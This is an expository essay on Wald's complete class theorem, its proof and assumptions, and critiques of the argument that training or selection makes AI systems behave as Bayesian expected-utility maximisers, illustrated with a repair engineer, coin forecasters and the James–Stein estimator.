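# How little dominance over all states constrains a trained AI system, and what training enforces instead

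## States, losses, dominance and the complete class theorem

Statistical decision theory is the mathematical study of choice under incomplete information. Someone has to act, and the loss from each action depends on the state of the world, which the available data only partly reveal. Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gave the theory its general form. One of the theory's central results, the complete class theorem, concerns ways of choosing for which no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Roughly, anyone who chooses like this acts as if they had assigned a probability to each state and then picked whatever does best on average under those probabilities. Statisticians call someone who actually does this a Bayesian.

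Some writers on artificial intelligence use the theorem to argue that capable trained systems will be coherent, meaning that one set of probabilities and one utility function, whatever they are, can represent everything the system does. How much the theorem supports this argument depends on how little coherence rules out when any probabilities are allowed, and on whether training removes the kind of waste the theorem describes. Settling either point requires exact definitions.

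### An engineer and two plants

Suppose a firm has one repair engineer and two plants, one in the north and one in the south. A machine has broken down at one of them, and nobody at the depot knows which. The engineer can drive north, drive south, or wait at the depot until somebody phones. Driving to the right plant costs nothing extra, driving to the wrong one costs 9 thousand pounds, and waiting costs 8 thousand wherever the fault is.

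| Action | Fault in the north | Fault in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Drive south | 9 | 0 |
| Drive north | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at the depot | 8 | 8 |

The numbers come from *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018). Its example has no engineer and gives the numbers as utilities of (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2). Subtracting each utility from 10 turns it into a loss.

A *state* is one complete way the world might be. It determines how bad each action is and how the data are generated. The example has two states, and the *loss* L(s, a) measures how bad action a is in state s. A *decision rule*, called a *policy* in machine learning, maps what the chooser observes to an action, possibly with randomisation; d(a | x) is the probability that rule d takes action a after observation x. When the engineer has nothing to observe, a rule is just one of the three actions or a lottery over them.

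Now put a warning panel in the depot that lights up for the correct plant four times in five. There are nine rules without randomisation, since the engineer can pair either reading with any of three actions. To compare them one needs the *risk*, which is a rule's expected loss in one given state:

R(s, d) = Σₓ P(x | s) · Σₐ d(a | x) · L(s, a)

Here P(x | s) is the chance of observation x when the state is s. The rule "drive wherever the panel points" has risk 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 if the fault is in the north and, by symmetry, the same risk if it is in the south, so its risk vector is (1.8, 1.8). The rule "always drive north" has the risk vector (0, 9). So far, the only probabilities used are those of the panel's readings given the fault's location, not the probability that the fault is in the north.

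One rule *dominates* another when its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. Following the panel dominates staying at the depot, because 1.8 is less than 8 in both states. It does not dominate driving north, which has risk 0 when the fault is in the north. A rule that no available rule dominates is *undominated*, or *admissible* in statistics. Rougier (2017) points out in *Statistical Decision Theory* that an undominated rule need not dominate a given dominated rule. Always driving north is undominated and staying at the depot is dominated, but an engineer who switched from staying to always driving north would have a risk of 9 instead of 8 whenever the fault was in the south.

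Probabilities of states come in with the *prior*, a set of non-negative weights π(s) on the states that sum to one. A *full-support prior* gives every state some positive weight (Demski's word for it is "non-dogmatic"). Given a prior, a single number summarises a rule:

r(π, d) = Σₛ π(s) · R(s, d)

A rule is *Bayes-optimal* for π when no available rule makes this weighted sum lower. Let p be the weight on a northern fault. Always driving north gives a sum of 9(1 − p), always driving south gives 9p, and following the panel gives 1.8 whatever p is. The panel is worth following for any p between 0.2 and 0.8. At p = 0.9 the best rule is to drive north and ignore the panel.

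The engineer gets the same answer by looking at the panel first and then reasoning about it. Rougier proves that a rule that minimises the weighted sum can be found one observation at a time, by updating the prior on the observation with Bayes's theorem and then taking the action with the lowest expected loss under the updated weights. With p = 0.9 and the panel lit for the south, the updated weights are proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the north and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the south. The north still has about 69 per cent of the total, so the engineer drives north. Updating on evidence follows from minimising average risk and need not be assumed separately, because the sum splits into separate terms, one for each observation.

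### Why nobody should stay at the depot

Without the panel, staying has losses of (8, 8). It is undominated if the engineer must pick one of the three actions outright, because driving south loses 9 when the fault is in the north, and driving north loses 9 when it is in the south.

If the engineer tosses a fair coin to decide where to drive, his expected loss is 4.5 in either state, so the coin toss dominates staying, which has risk vector (8, 8). More generally, a lottery that sends him south with probability q has risk vector (9q, 9(1 − q)), which dominates staying for every q from 1/9 to 8/9.

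No prior makes staying at the depot optimal either. With weight p on the north, the two trips have expected losses of 9p and 9(1 − p), and the smaller of these is never above 4.5, while staying has a loss of 8. The complete class theorem generalizes the link between this result and the existence, once lotteries are available, of a single rule that does better than staying in every state.

### The theorem and its proof

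Suppose there are finitely many states, observations and actions, that every loss is a real number, and that rules may randomise. Then a rule is undominated if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior.

The name comes from a slightly weaker statement of the theorem. Wald calls a class of rules *complete* if every rule outside the class is dominated by one inside it. The Bayes-optimal rules for all possible priors form a complete class, so a person who looks only among them misses no undominated rule.

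The harder half of the proof, which shows that every undominated rule is Bayes-optimal, is geometrical. With k states, each rule's risk vector is a point in k-dimensional space, and the proof uses the set of all points that some rule achieves. This set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Each point on the segment is reached by using one rule with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ, because the risk in each state is then the same weighted average of the two rules' risks. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* prove that the set is convex and that every randomised rule is a mixture of the finitely many non-randomised rules. The set therefore has flat faces and finitely many corners. In the engineer's case without the panel, it is the triangle with corners (9, 0), (0, 9) and (8, 8).

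Next, let r be the risk vector of an undominated rule. A point improves on r if it is no higher than r in any coordinate and lower in at least one. With two states, these points fill the quadrant below and to the left of r. They also form a convex set, which does not overlap the set of achievable risk vectors because r is undominated.

Two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a flat boundary, which is a line with two states, a plane with three, and a *hyperplane* in general. So there are a nonzero vector v and a number c such that v · x ≥ c for every achievable point x and v · y ≤ c for every point y that would improve on r. The point r is achievable, so v · r ≥ c. There are also improvements arbitrarily close to r, so v · r ≤ c. Hence v · r = c, and the hyperplane passes through r.

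The vector v is at right angles to the hyperplane (it is the *normal*), and it is a prior except for its scale. None of its entries can be negative. Lowering the s-th coordinate of r by a positive amount t and leaving the others alone gives an improvement, so v · r − t·vₛ ≤ c = v · r, which forces vₛ ≥ 0. Dividing v by the sum of its entries gives non-negative weights π that add up to one. For every achievable x, the inequality becomes π · x ≥ π · r, where π · x is the weighted sum of risks. No rule has a lower weighted sum than the one the proof began with, so that rule is Bayes-optimal for π.

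For the coin-tossing engineer, the boundary is the line through (9, 0) and (0, 9). Its normal is (1, 1), which rescales to the prior (1/2, 1/2), the only prior that makes coin-tossing optimal. Always driving north is at a corner of the triangle, where many lines touch the triangle without cutting into it. Any prior with a weight of 1/2 or more on the north makes always driving north optimal. So the prior from the proof need not be unique, and behaviour may determine it only to within a wide range.

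The argument as given allows some weights to be zero, but in the finite case one can always find a prior without zeros. The picture shows why for two states. A weight of zero on the south makes the boundary line vertical. If r lay partway up a vertical face, moving down the face would lower the risk in the south without changing the risk in the north, so r would be dominated. Since r is undominated, it must lie at the bottom corner of the face, where the line can be tilted slightly to make both weights positive.

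Conversely, a rule that is Bayes-optimal for a full-support prior is never dominated. Suppose another rule dominated it. That rule's risk would be no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and the prior gives every state positive weight. Its prior-weighted sum of risks would then be strictly lower, which contradicts optimality.

Full support matters because a plan that is optimal under a prior without it can still be dominated. An engineer who puts weight 1 on a northern fault will drive north, but he is indifferent between leaving his telephone on and switching it off. With it off, his losses are, say, (0, 12), because he can't be redirected if the fault is elsewhere. Both plans have expected loss 0 under his prior, although leaving the telephone on dominates switching it off.

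With infinitely many actions, the achievable points can form a set with a smooth edge, such as a disc that touches the vertical axis at one point. No rule dominates that point, since no other has so low a risk in the north. But the only line touching the disc there is vertical, which puts weight 1 on the north and 0 on the south. If the south gets any positive weight, some point slightly further down the edge does better on average. Rougier states the theorem with positive priors and requires only finitely many states, so his version needs the further conditions given above. A continuous range of observations can also produce a smooth edge. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020), which treats the parallel problem of weighing different people's utilities, cites a 1953 theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell that every undominated point of a closed convex set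 is still a limit of points that are optimal under strictly positive weights.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The first step of the proof uses mixing, and the theorem is false without it. If the engineer can't use lotteries, the achievable set is three isolated points, and staying at the depot is undominated even though no prior makes it optimal. Lotteries are needed to rule out staying, but Bayesians have little use for them. In general, once the prior is fixed, some rule without randomisation does as well as any mixture. At the prior (1/2, 1/2), for example, the coin toss, the trip north and the trip south all score 4.5.

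This is a problem for anyone who wants to derive probability from nothing, because lotteries already contain probabilities, as do the chances P(x | s) that link states to data. Demski concedes both points and sketches a repair for each. He makes each observation part of the state, so that "fault in the north, panel wrong" becomes a state of its own and P(x | s) is always 0 or 1. He treats the coins similarly, as further facts about the world that the chooser can observe. He says the second repair takes much more work than the first, and he only outlines it.

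The loss function is also a large assumption. Wald takes it as given in the problem, and grants that it may be hard to write down, especially when the decision is whether to accept a scientific hypothesis. Demski would start with only a ranking of outcomes within each state and get numerical values from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which turns suitably consistent preferences over lotteries into a utility scale. Both approaches assume what the chooser cares about in each state and derive only the prior.

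Even the prior has meaning only relative to the scale of the losses. Suppose the firm's accountant doubles every loss in the northern state. No comparison within a state changes, so the same rules dominate one another as before. But the boundary line for the coin toss now runs from (18, 0) to (0, 9), which gives a prior of (1/3, 2/3) instead of (1/2, 1/2). The engineer's behaviour hasn't changed, so an observer who knows only that behaviour cannot tell whether he thinks a northern fault is less likely or minds it less.

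### What Wald wanted it for

Wald wanted one framework for designing statistical procedures that would cover any decision and any sequence of experiments. He was not trying to show that rational people have priors. He complained that until about 1940 the available theory, apart from scattered results, covered only hypothesis testing and estimation, and only experiments planned in a single stage. A typical problem in his book is a factory lot with an unknown share of defective units. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the inspector has to decide how many to draw, whether to draw more after seeing the first few, and when to accept or reject the lot. Wald's risk is the expected cost of sampling plus the expected loss from a wrong decision.

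Wald used dominance to discard bad procedures without arguing over priors. In one example, a statistician takes nine measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and has to decide whether its unknown mean is below zero. She could use the average of the nine or their median. Wald gives no penalty for a wrong decision when the true mean is very close to zero, so the two procedures have equal risk there, and the average has lower risk everywhere else. The average therefore dominates the median, whatever anyone believes about the true mean.

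Wald credits the concept of a complete class to Erich Lehmann, who worked out a special case. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) then gave the general result that, under weak conditions, for any procedure there is one that is Bayes-optimal for some prior and has no higher risk in any state. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) treated the finite case separately in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*. For problems with infinitely many states, Wald's book adds rules whose shortfall from the optimum shrinks to zero along a sequence of priors, and shows that this wider class is complete under very general conditions.

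"In many statistical problems the existence of an a priori distribution cannot be postulated," he writes, and where one does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. He says he discusses Bayes solutions mainly because they help to describe the complete classes. This description is useful even without a prior. When there are just two candidate distributions and a fixed number of observations, every Bayes-optimal procedure computes how much more probable the data are under one distribution than under the other and compares that ratio with a threshold. Changing the prior only moves the threshold, so a statistician without a prior can ignore all other tests and choose only a threshold, on whatever grounds seem good to her.

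When no prior is available, Wald suggested making that last choice with the *minimax* rule, which makes the worst risk over all states as small as possible. He had studied this rule in a 1939 paper, but he did not connect the decision problem with the theory of games until 1945. In that game, Nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the rule, though Wald admits in his book that one can hardly suppose Nature wants to do harm. For the engineer without a panel, the minimax rule is to toss a fair coin. This rule is also Bayes-optimal for the prior (1/2, 1/2), the prior under which the lowest achievable average loss is highest.

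### What training does

A neural network's policy is determined by a long list of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and training changes them slightly a very large number of times. At each step, the training program draws a batch of tasks from the *training distribution*, the probabilities with which tasks or states come up during training. It runs the network on the batch, scores the outputs with a loss function, and moves the parameters a little in a direction that would lower the average loss on those tasks. When a language model learns from text, each task is to predict the next fragment of a document, and the loss is high when the model gave the actual fragment a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, which training aims to raise, and a reward is a loss with its sign reversed. Over many steps, training tends to lower Σₛ D(s) · R(s, d), where D is the training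 distribution and d is the network's current policy. The policy's *excess average loss* is how far this quantity is above the lowest achievable value. Often several policies have the same average loss but differ in other ways, and *inductive bias* is whatever in the architecture or the training procedure favours one of them over the others. The program never compares two policies state by state to check whether one dominates the other, and a state that never comes up in training adds nothing to the average.

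## The argument that training away waste yields a system with a prior

People who expect capable trained systems to act like Bayesians usually expect selection to produce the prior, rather than a designer to build it in. Selection here means any process that keeps what scores well and discards or alters what scores badly, such as gradient training, natural selection or competition between firms. The strongest version of the argument runs as follows.

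1. Strong selection removes behaviour that gives up something the process rewards and gets nothing in return.
2. To waste something in this sense is to follow a dominated policy, and every dominated policy wastes something.
3. By the complete class theorem, every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.
4. So a system that has undergone strong enough selection behaves as if it had a prior and chose whatever does best on average under it.

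The claim about selection is attractive because it requires little knowledge of the training distribution. If one policy dominates another, and the training distribution gives every state some positive weight, the dominating policy has the lower average loss, for the same reason that no dominated rule is optimal under a full-support prior. The engineer who follows the panel therefore does better on average than the one who stays at the depot, whatever share of the faults is in the north, so we can predict which policy will have the lower average loss without knowing that share. The argument doesn't depend on the architecture, so it would also apply to a neural network, a bacterium or a firm. Whether real training removes all such waste is a separate question, but we can assume for now that it does.

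### Waste without a bookmaker

Older arguments for probabilities and utilities need an opponent. In a *Dutch book*, someone's probabilities don't add up, and a bookmaker offers him a set of bets that together are certain to lose. Suppose the engineer will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the fault is in the north, and 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it is in the south. He buys both for £1.20 and collects £1. In a *money pump*, the victim prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry, and pays a little each time he trades his way round the circle.

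Demski, in *Complete Class*, finds the Dutch book and money pump arguments unsatisfying, although he had earlier derived all of decision theory from them. The Dutch book treats belief as willingness to bet, and the money pump treats preference as willingness to pay. In both, a person's actual decisions count as faulty because of what would happen in an imaginary game with money. Like many philosophers, Demski thinks the Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency in someone's beliefs but doesn't prove that the person must be consistent. He grants that both arguments have practical uses. The victim could lose time instead of money, since a person who keeps changing his mind about flavours never gets any ice cream. But this example works only if the person doesn't notice the lost time and take it into account.

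The complete class theorem compares policies within the decision problem a person actually faces. You can show the engineer at the depot that he is making a mistake by offering him a plan that leaves him better off, without anyone having to exploit him. This makes the theorem a better fit for trained systems than the betting arguments, because a network that wastes something on its own tasks gets a worse score even though training involves no bookmaker. Demski was writing about the foundations of decision theory and about helping people reason better, and he doesn't claim that training will give networks priors.

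### Bacteria, rocks and option prices

The alignment researcher John Wentworth explicitly takes the step from foundations to selected systems. He has proposed a search for *selection theorems*, which would describe the kinds of agent that selection produces across a broad class of environments, and he counts the existing coherence theorems as early examples. In the discussion below his post *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (Wentworth, 2021), he says he wants the claim that the bacterium *E. coli* approximates a Bayesian expected utility maximiser to mean something that isn't also true of a rock. Anyone can describe a rock as maximising a utility function that ranks lying still highest, and nothing the rock does could refute the description. He thinks the coherence theorems give the claim that meaning through "nontrivial sufficient conditions (like e.g. pareto optimality)". Pareto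 optimality is the economists' term for being undominated.

He is right that the condition can fail, provided somebody fixes the loss in advance. Suppose a biologist scores a bacterium by its sugar intake minus the energy it spends, in each of several kinds of pond. If another possible strain would score at least as well in every kind of pond and better in one, then no full-support prior makes the bacterium's behaviour optimal, and calling it a Bayesian maximiser of net sugar is false. The description of the rock can't be false in this way, because whoever gives it picks the utility function after watching the rock. So the claim about bacteria has content, though how much is less clear, because the biologist fixed the loss but left the prior free.

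Wentworth compares finding an agent's prior to inferring probabilities from financial markets. The prices of a range of options on a share imply a probability for each possible share price on the day the options expire. With an agent, the trade-offs it accepts take the place of the prices. The engineer who follows the panel, for example, turns down both always driving north and always driving south. From these two refusals, an observer can narrow his weight on the north to the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, but no further.

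### What "having a prior" could mean

The conclusion that a system "has a prior" could mean that some prior describes its behaviour, that the system computes with that prior, or that the prior is reasonable. The theorem supports only the first of these claims.

The theorem doesn't support the claim about computation, because it concerns only the mapping from observations to actions. Suppose the firm replaces the engineer with a driverless van and a relay that sends the van wherever the panel points. A range of priors makes this policy optimal, and the relay stores none of them. A program that stores the weight 1/2, updates it on the panel's reading and calculates the expected losses would send the van to the same places, so the theorem applies equally to the relay and the program.

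The program and the relay behave differently if the cost of waiting falls from 8 to 1. The program gives a probability of 0.8 to the plant the panel points at, calculates an expected loss of 1.8 from driving there, and keeps the van at the depot. The relay still sends the van out. Its policy was undominated at the old cost, but staying put dominates it at the new one. Training over many different waiting costs would have removed the relay, as a defender of the argument could point out, but a longer table that lists an action for every cost and every reading would survive this training too.

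Wentworth calls the existing theorems "pretty weak" and doesn't claim that they settle this. He is most interested in whether selected systems have separate internal parts for a model of the world, for goals and for search. He expects that large systems selected in complex environments will have this kind of structure, based on an informal argument from earlier work on learned optimisation. Finding a good strategy means narrowing down a very large set of candidates. Training can do part of the narrowing, but whatever it settles has to work across the whole range of environments. The trained system can do the rest while it runs, using data about the environment it is in. If the best action varies a lot, in ways that such data reveal, it is better to leave much of the search to the system itself. He also cites simulations in which goals that varied in a modular way led to the evolution of modular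 systems, though he knows of no general theorem behind the result. The argument may well be sound, but it relies on the variety of environments and on how much training can settle in advance, and the complete class theorem involves neither.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, defends Bayesianism without requiring anything to compute with a prior. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had made a case for frequentist methods, which use no prior over states and instead guarantee something about how often or how badly they go wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Bayesianism is meant as a background account of why methods work, not as a set of tools for every problem, so whenever a frequentist method succeeds there should be a Bayesian explanation. Another participant, who works on causal inference, doubted that there always is one. He cited an algorithm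 that recovers causal structure from data in a setting where he knows of nobody who can write down the probabilities that Bayes's theorem requires.

Yudkowsky lists the complete class theorem among the results that someone would have to refute to change his mind, although he says that he understands it the least of them and that his view probably doesn't depend on it much. He tests a theory of reasoning by asking whether it still gives wrong answers with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior, meaning roughly one whose probabilities match how often things happen. A defence of Bayesian reasoning can assume a good prior, as this test does, but anyone making a prediction about trained systems has to explain where the good prior comes from.

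The theorem doesn't explain why a system has one prior rather than another. Demski writes that it argues for "some" prior, and that other considerations push realistic agents towards priors that spread their weight widely. One of his commenters, cousin_it, had worked out a version without probabilities, in which any undominated merger of two agents maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. He found that the theory "sheds no light" on how to choose the weights.

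### Rationalising a choice and producing it

The sharpest objection to the argument came from jessicata, in a comment on *Complete Class*. Demski had pointed out that the proof still works if each state is replaced by a person. The loss in a state becomes a loss to that person, and the prior becomes the weight each person gets in a collective decision. Every undominated decision then maximises some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. jessicata replied that this shows only that one can *rationalise* the decision as maximising a weighted sum after it has been made, not that anyone reached it by maximising one.

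Her example is Nash bargaining, in which two parties settle on the agreement that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 10 units of gain in any way they like. The product is largest when each gets 5, but no weighted sum of their gains picks out that division. With equal weights, every division scores the same, so 5 each is optimal, but so is 9 and 1. With unequal weights, the sum is largest when the person with the larger weight gets everything.

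She adds that the criticism works against Bayesianism too. Suppose the engineer without a panel follows Wald's minimax rule, which guards against the worst state. With the original costs he tosses a fair coin, which implies a prior of (1/2, 1/2). Then suppose the northern machines become more valuable, so that driving south when the fault is in the north costs 18 instead of 9. Minimax now sends him south with probability 1/3, for an expected loss of 6 in either state. This is optimal only under a prior of (1/3, 2/3), so his implied probability of a northern fault has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although he has learnt nothing about where machines break down. An engineer who believed the odds were even would respond to the new cost by driving north every time. A prior inferred from the minimax engineer's behaviour in the old problem would therefore give the wrong prediction in the new one.

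"I basically agree with this criticism," Demski answered, and he said he would like to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the bargaining analogy would lead to. Later in the discussion he suggested looking at bargaining between parties with different ideas of fairness, who may each have reason to refuse some agreements that would leave everyone better off, so as not to be exploited. A theory of individual choice modelled on this would reject the assumption that an agent should always take an option that is better in some states and worse in none.

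### Whose preferences?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to what the complete class theorem assumes about preferences. He denies that any theorem shows that an agent must be representable as maximising expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Of the results he lists, the complete class theorem comes closest, since it concerns dominated policies and expected utility. But he points out that it assumes the agent's preferences over actions in each set of circumstances are *complete* and *transitive*, so it doesn't apply to agents whose preferences lack either property. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility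 maximisers*, a post of April 2026, makes the blunter complaint that the theorem presupposes a utility function.

Thornley doubts the assumption of completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If he were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make him prefer it. If he still has no preference after the dollar is added, he has a *preferential gap*, and his preferences are incomplete. Such preferences seem to leave him open to losing money, since he could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that the chooser can avoid this by never choosing an option that he likes less than one he has already turned down. Having turned down the egg with the dollar, he won't accept the egg without it, so he keeps the album. This policy doesn't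 require him to act against any preference, because he never preferred the egg alone to the album.

In the discussion that followed, a critic replied that any plain-English statement of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions. Thornley accepted that an agent must be representable as an expected utility maximiser if it has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies. They still disagreed about how serious it was that earlier writers had left out the condition on preferences.

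For a trained system, the training loss trivially meets the condition. It gives every output a number, so its ranking of outputs is complete and transitive, and the theorem applies to policies scored by that loss. But the utility function in the resulting description is then the trainer's loss with its sign reversed, so the description doesn't show that the system has preferences of its own, let alone complete ones.

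### Expected utility from the choice of a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* tries to do without an assumed utility function. Resting expected utility on consequences alone is an old project, and Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, is an earlier attempt. In the 2026 version, an agent faces a *scenario*, which is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action it can take. Each lottery gives probabilities to the same finite set of outcomes. There are two axioms:

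- *Consequentialism*: the agent's choice, which may be random, depends on the list of lotteries and on nothing else.
- *Reflective stability*: suppose the agent must pick a successor, who will then face a scenario drawn at random. If at least one candidate would produce the same outcome probabilities in every scenario as the agent itself would, the agent's pick must give the same overall outcome probabilities as picking such a candidate.

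The consequentialism axiom is very permissive. An agent that always takes the first action on the list satisfies it, and so does an agent that assigns numbers to outcomes and takes the action whose expected value is closest to 12. Reflective stability accounts for most of the exclusions. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky describes the general idea as building only successors that think similarly in the relevant respect. He gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough. Satisficing isn't reflectively stable, because a satisficer would approve of another satisficer as its successor but might also approve of a maximiser, whose results would be good enough too.

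The theorem is that a consequentialist agent satisfies reflective stability, for any number of scenarios, if and only if it maximises expected utility. The proof begins with the changes in outcome probabilities that an agent could have made but didn't. If the agent passed up a change in one scenario and the opposite change in another, one can combine these scenarios with a third, in which every action has the same result, to construct two succession problems in which the agent faces identical lists of lotteries. The candidate who behaves like the agent is first on the list in one problem and second in the other. Consequentialism requires the same choice from identical lists, so the agent fails to pick the candidate who behaves like it in at least one problem. A stable agent therefore never passes up both a change and its opposite. Further steps show that all the changes it passes up lie on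 or to one side of a hyperplane. The hyperplane's normal has one entry for each outcome, and these entries are the utilities. If several options tie, a second utility function breaks the tie, then a third, and so on, up to one fewer than the number of outcomes.

Wald's theorem and the 2026 result both use a separating hyperplane, but in different spaces. In Wald's theorem, the losses are given and each coordinate is a state, so the vector normal to the hyperplane is a prior. The 2026 result takes the probabilities as given and uses outcomes as coordinates, which makes the normal a utility function. It therefore restricts the form of an agent's preferences but not its prior.

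Training also may not produce agents that satisfy the axioms. The post motivates reflective stability by arguing that an organisation can keep its way of behaving only if each leader picks a successor who behaves the same way. In ordinary training, the training program changes the parameters and the network does not choose its successor, so a low average loss is no direct reason to expect reflective stability. The post's author concedes that people rarely choose their successors either, but hopes that settling on a plan is enough like choosing the future self who will carry it out. A commenter objected to consequentialism on the grounds that someone may want to climb a mountain for the sake of climbing it. The author replied that climbing is better treated as an outcome than as an action, but accepted that the theorem fails for an agent that cares directly about its actions.

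*Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025) notes that the axioms of Savage (1954) and of Anscombe and Aumann (1963) yield a subjective belief about states as well as a utility function. Even there, the belief is whatever the agent's preferences imply. The 2026 theorem takes the agent's lotteries as given, and Wentworth had already objected that the probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have to come from somewhere other than the theorem. An engineer who is almost certain, for no good reason, that every fault is in the north can satisfy both axioms by working out his lotteries from that belief, choosing among them by expected utility, and appointing a successor who does the same.

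## Useless rules that no other rule dominates

A rule that no other rule dominates can still perform very badly, and a dominated rule can come close to the best possible performance. Both happen in ordinary statistical problems, so training could remove every dominated policy and still leave a system that does its tasks badly.

### The forecaster who always announces zero

A forecaster has to announce a probability p that a coin will land heads. The penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. The states are the coin's possible biases, and a coin of bias q lands heads with probability q. In state q, the risk of announcing p is

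q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the risk of announcing q, which is the lowest possible in that state. The term (p − q)² is the added risk of announcing p instead.

Someone who always announces zero therefore has risk q. For a coin of bias 0.9, that risk is 0.9, while announcing 0.9 has a risk of only 0.09. A person who knows nothing about the coin can announce 0.5 every time, which has a risk of 0.25 whatever the bias. That is lower than the risk of announcing zero whenever the bias is above 0.25.

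No other rule dominates the rule of always announcing zero. When q = 0, the coin always lands tails, so this rule has zero risk, while a rule with any chance of announcing a positive number has positive risk.

A commenter on *Complete Class* used this example to show that Demski had misstated the theorem by claiming that every undominated rule is optimal for some full-support prior. Under squared error, the best announcement is the average bias under the prior, which is above zero unless the prior puts all its weight on q = 0. Always announcing zero is therefore optimal only for that prior. Demski agreed, but suspected that his claim still held with finitely many actions, and it does in this example. If the forecaster may announce only multiples of 0.1, zero is the best announcement whenever the average bias is below 0.05. Some full-support priors have an average that low, so the rule is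 optimal for them, even though its forecasts are no better than before.

Always announcing zero remains undominated even if the forecaster first watches 100 flips, though he would still announce zero after seeing 80 heads. A rival who announces zero if she sees no heads and a positive number otherwise does not dominate him. For a coin with bias q, announcing a positive number p has a lower expected loss than announcing zero only if p is below 2q. Because there are finitely many possible records of 100 flips, the rival has a smallest positive announcement. If a coin's bias is positive but less than half that number, all her positive announcements have a higher expected loss than zero. If all biases are equally likely, always announcing zero has an average loss of 0.5. The Bayes-optimal rule for that prior, which adds one to the number of heads and divides by 102, has an average loss of 0.168.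 Someone who knew each coin's bias would average 0.167.

### A change of penalty

Which rules are undominated depends on the loss function. Under *log loss*, the usual training loss for language models, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, consider coins with biases strictly between 0 and 1. Every such coin sometimes lands heads, so always announcing a zero probability of heads has infinite risk in every state, and always announcing one half dominates it.

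Log loss doesn't get rid of stubborn forecasters, though. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that always announcing 0.3 is undominated. If the bias is 0.3, every other announcement does worse, so a dominating rule would have to announce 0.3 after every record of flips that such a coin can produce. A coin of any other bias can produce the same records, only with different frequencies, so the supposed rival would always announce 0.3 too. If the bias is really 0.7, the stubborn forecaster's average loss per flip is

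−0.7 ln 0.3 − 0.3 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.950

The lowest achievable value is 0.611, and always announcing one half gives 0.693. The gap of 0.339 never closes, however many flips he sees.

The most obvious rule for the coin is to use the share of heads so far as the probability that the next flip is a head. After a run of only tails, this probability is zero, so under log loss a head on the next flip gives an infinite loss. Any coin can begin with such a run, so the rule's risk is infinite in every state. Adding half a head and half a tail to the record gives the rule (heads + ½)/(flips + 1), which dominates the obvious rule because its risk is finite in every state.

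How much this matters in practice depends on the number of flips. With a bias of 0.3, the chance that all the flips land the same way is 17 per cent after 5 flips and about 3 in 10 million billion after 100. Polson and Zantedeschi ran 10,000 simulations, keeping the obvious rule's announcements at least one millionth away from 0 and 1. After 5 flips its average loss was 1.286, compared with 0.694 for the adjusted formula. After 100 flips both averaged 0.616. By then the defect that makes the obvious rule dominated is too rare to notice. The undominated forecaster who always announces 0.3 can still lose a third of a unit on every flip.

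### Ten means

A laboratory measures ten quantities once each. The true values, or *means*, are θ₁ to θ₁₀, and each observation Xᵢ is θᵢ plus a normally distributed error eᵢ with variance 1. The loss is the sum of the ten squared errors in the laboratory's estimates.

A rule that ignores the instruments and guesses zero for all ten means is undominated, for much the same reason as the rule that always announces 0.3. If all ten means are zero, its risk is zero, so a rule that dominated it would also have to guess zero in that case, except on data with probability zero. Normal errors can be of any size, so the same data can occur whatever the means are. The other rule would therefore guess zero whatever the means are, and would do no better.

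Reporting the ten observations as they stand has a risk of 10 in every state, since each error has variance 1. It seems hard to improve on without knowing something about the quantities, but in 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule that dominates it. Let S be the sum of the squares of the ten observations. The James–Stein estimate of θᵢ is

(1 − 8/S) · Xᵢ

With k means the 8 becomes k − 2, and the result holds for three means or more. To see why it works, write the rule's total squared error as

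Σeᵢ² − 16 Σ eᵢXᵢ/S + 64/S

The first term has mean 10. For the second, integration by parts shows that with normal errors the mean of eᵢ·g(X) equals the mean of the derivative of g with respect to Xᵢ. Take g to be Xᵢ/S and add up the ten derivatives. The result is 10/S − 2S/S², or 8/S. The risk is therefore 10 − 128 E(1/S) + 64 E(1/S), where E means the average over possible data, and this simplifies to

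10 − 64 E(1/S)

S is never negative, so the risk is below 10 in every state. The total risk improves, but the estimate of a particular mean may get worse.

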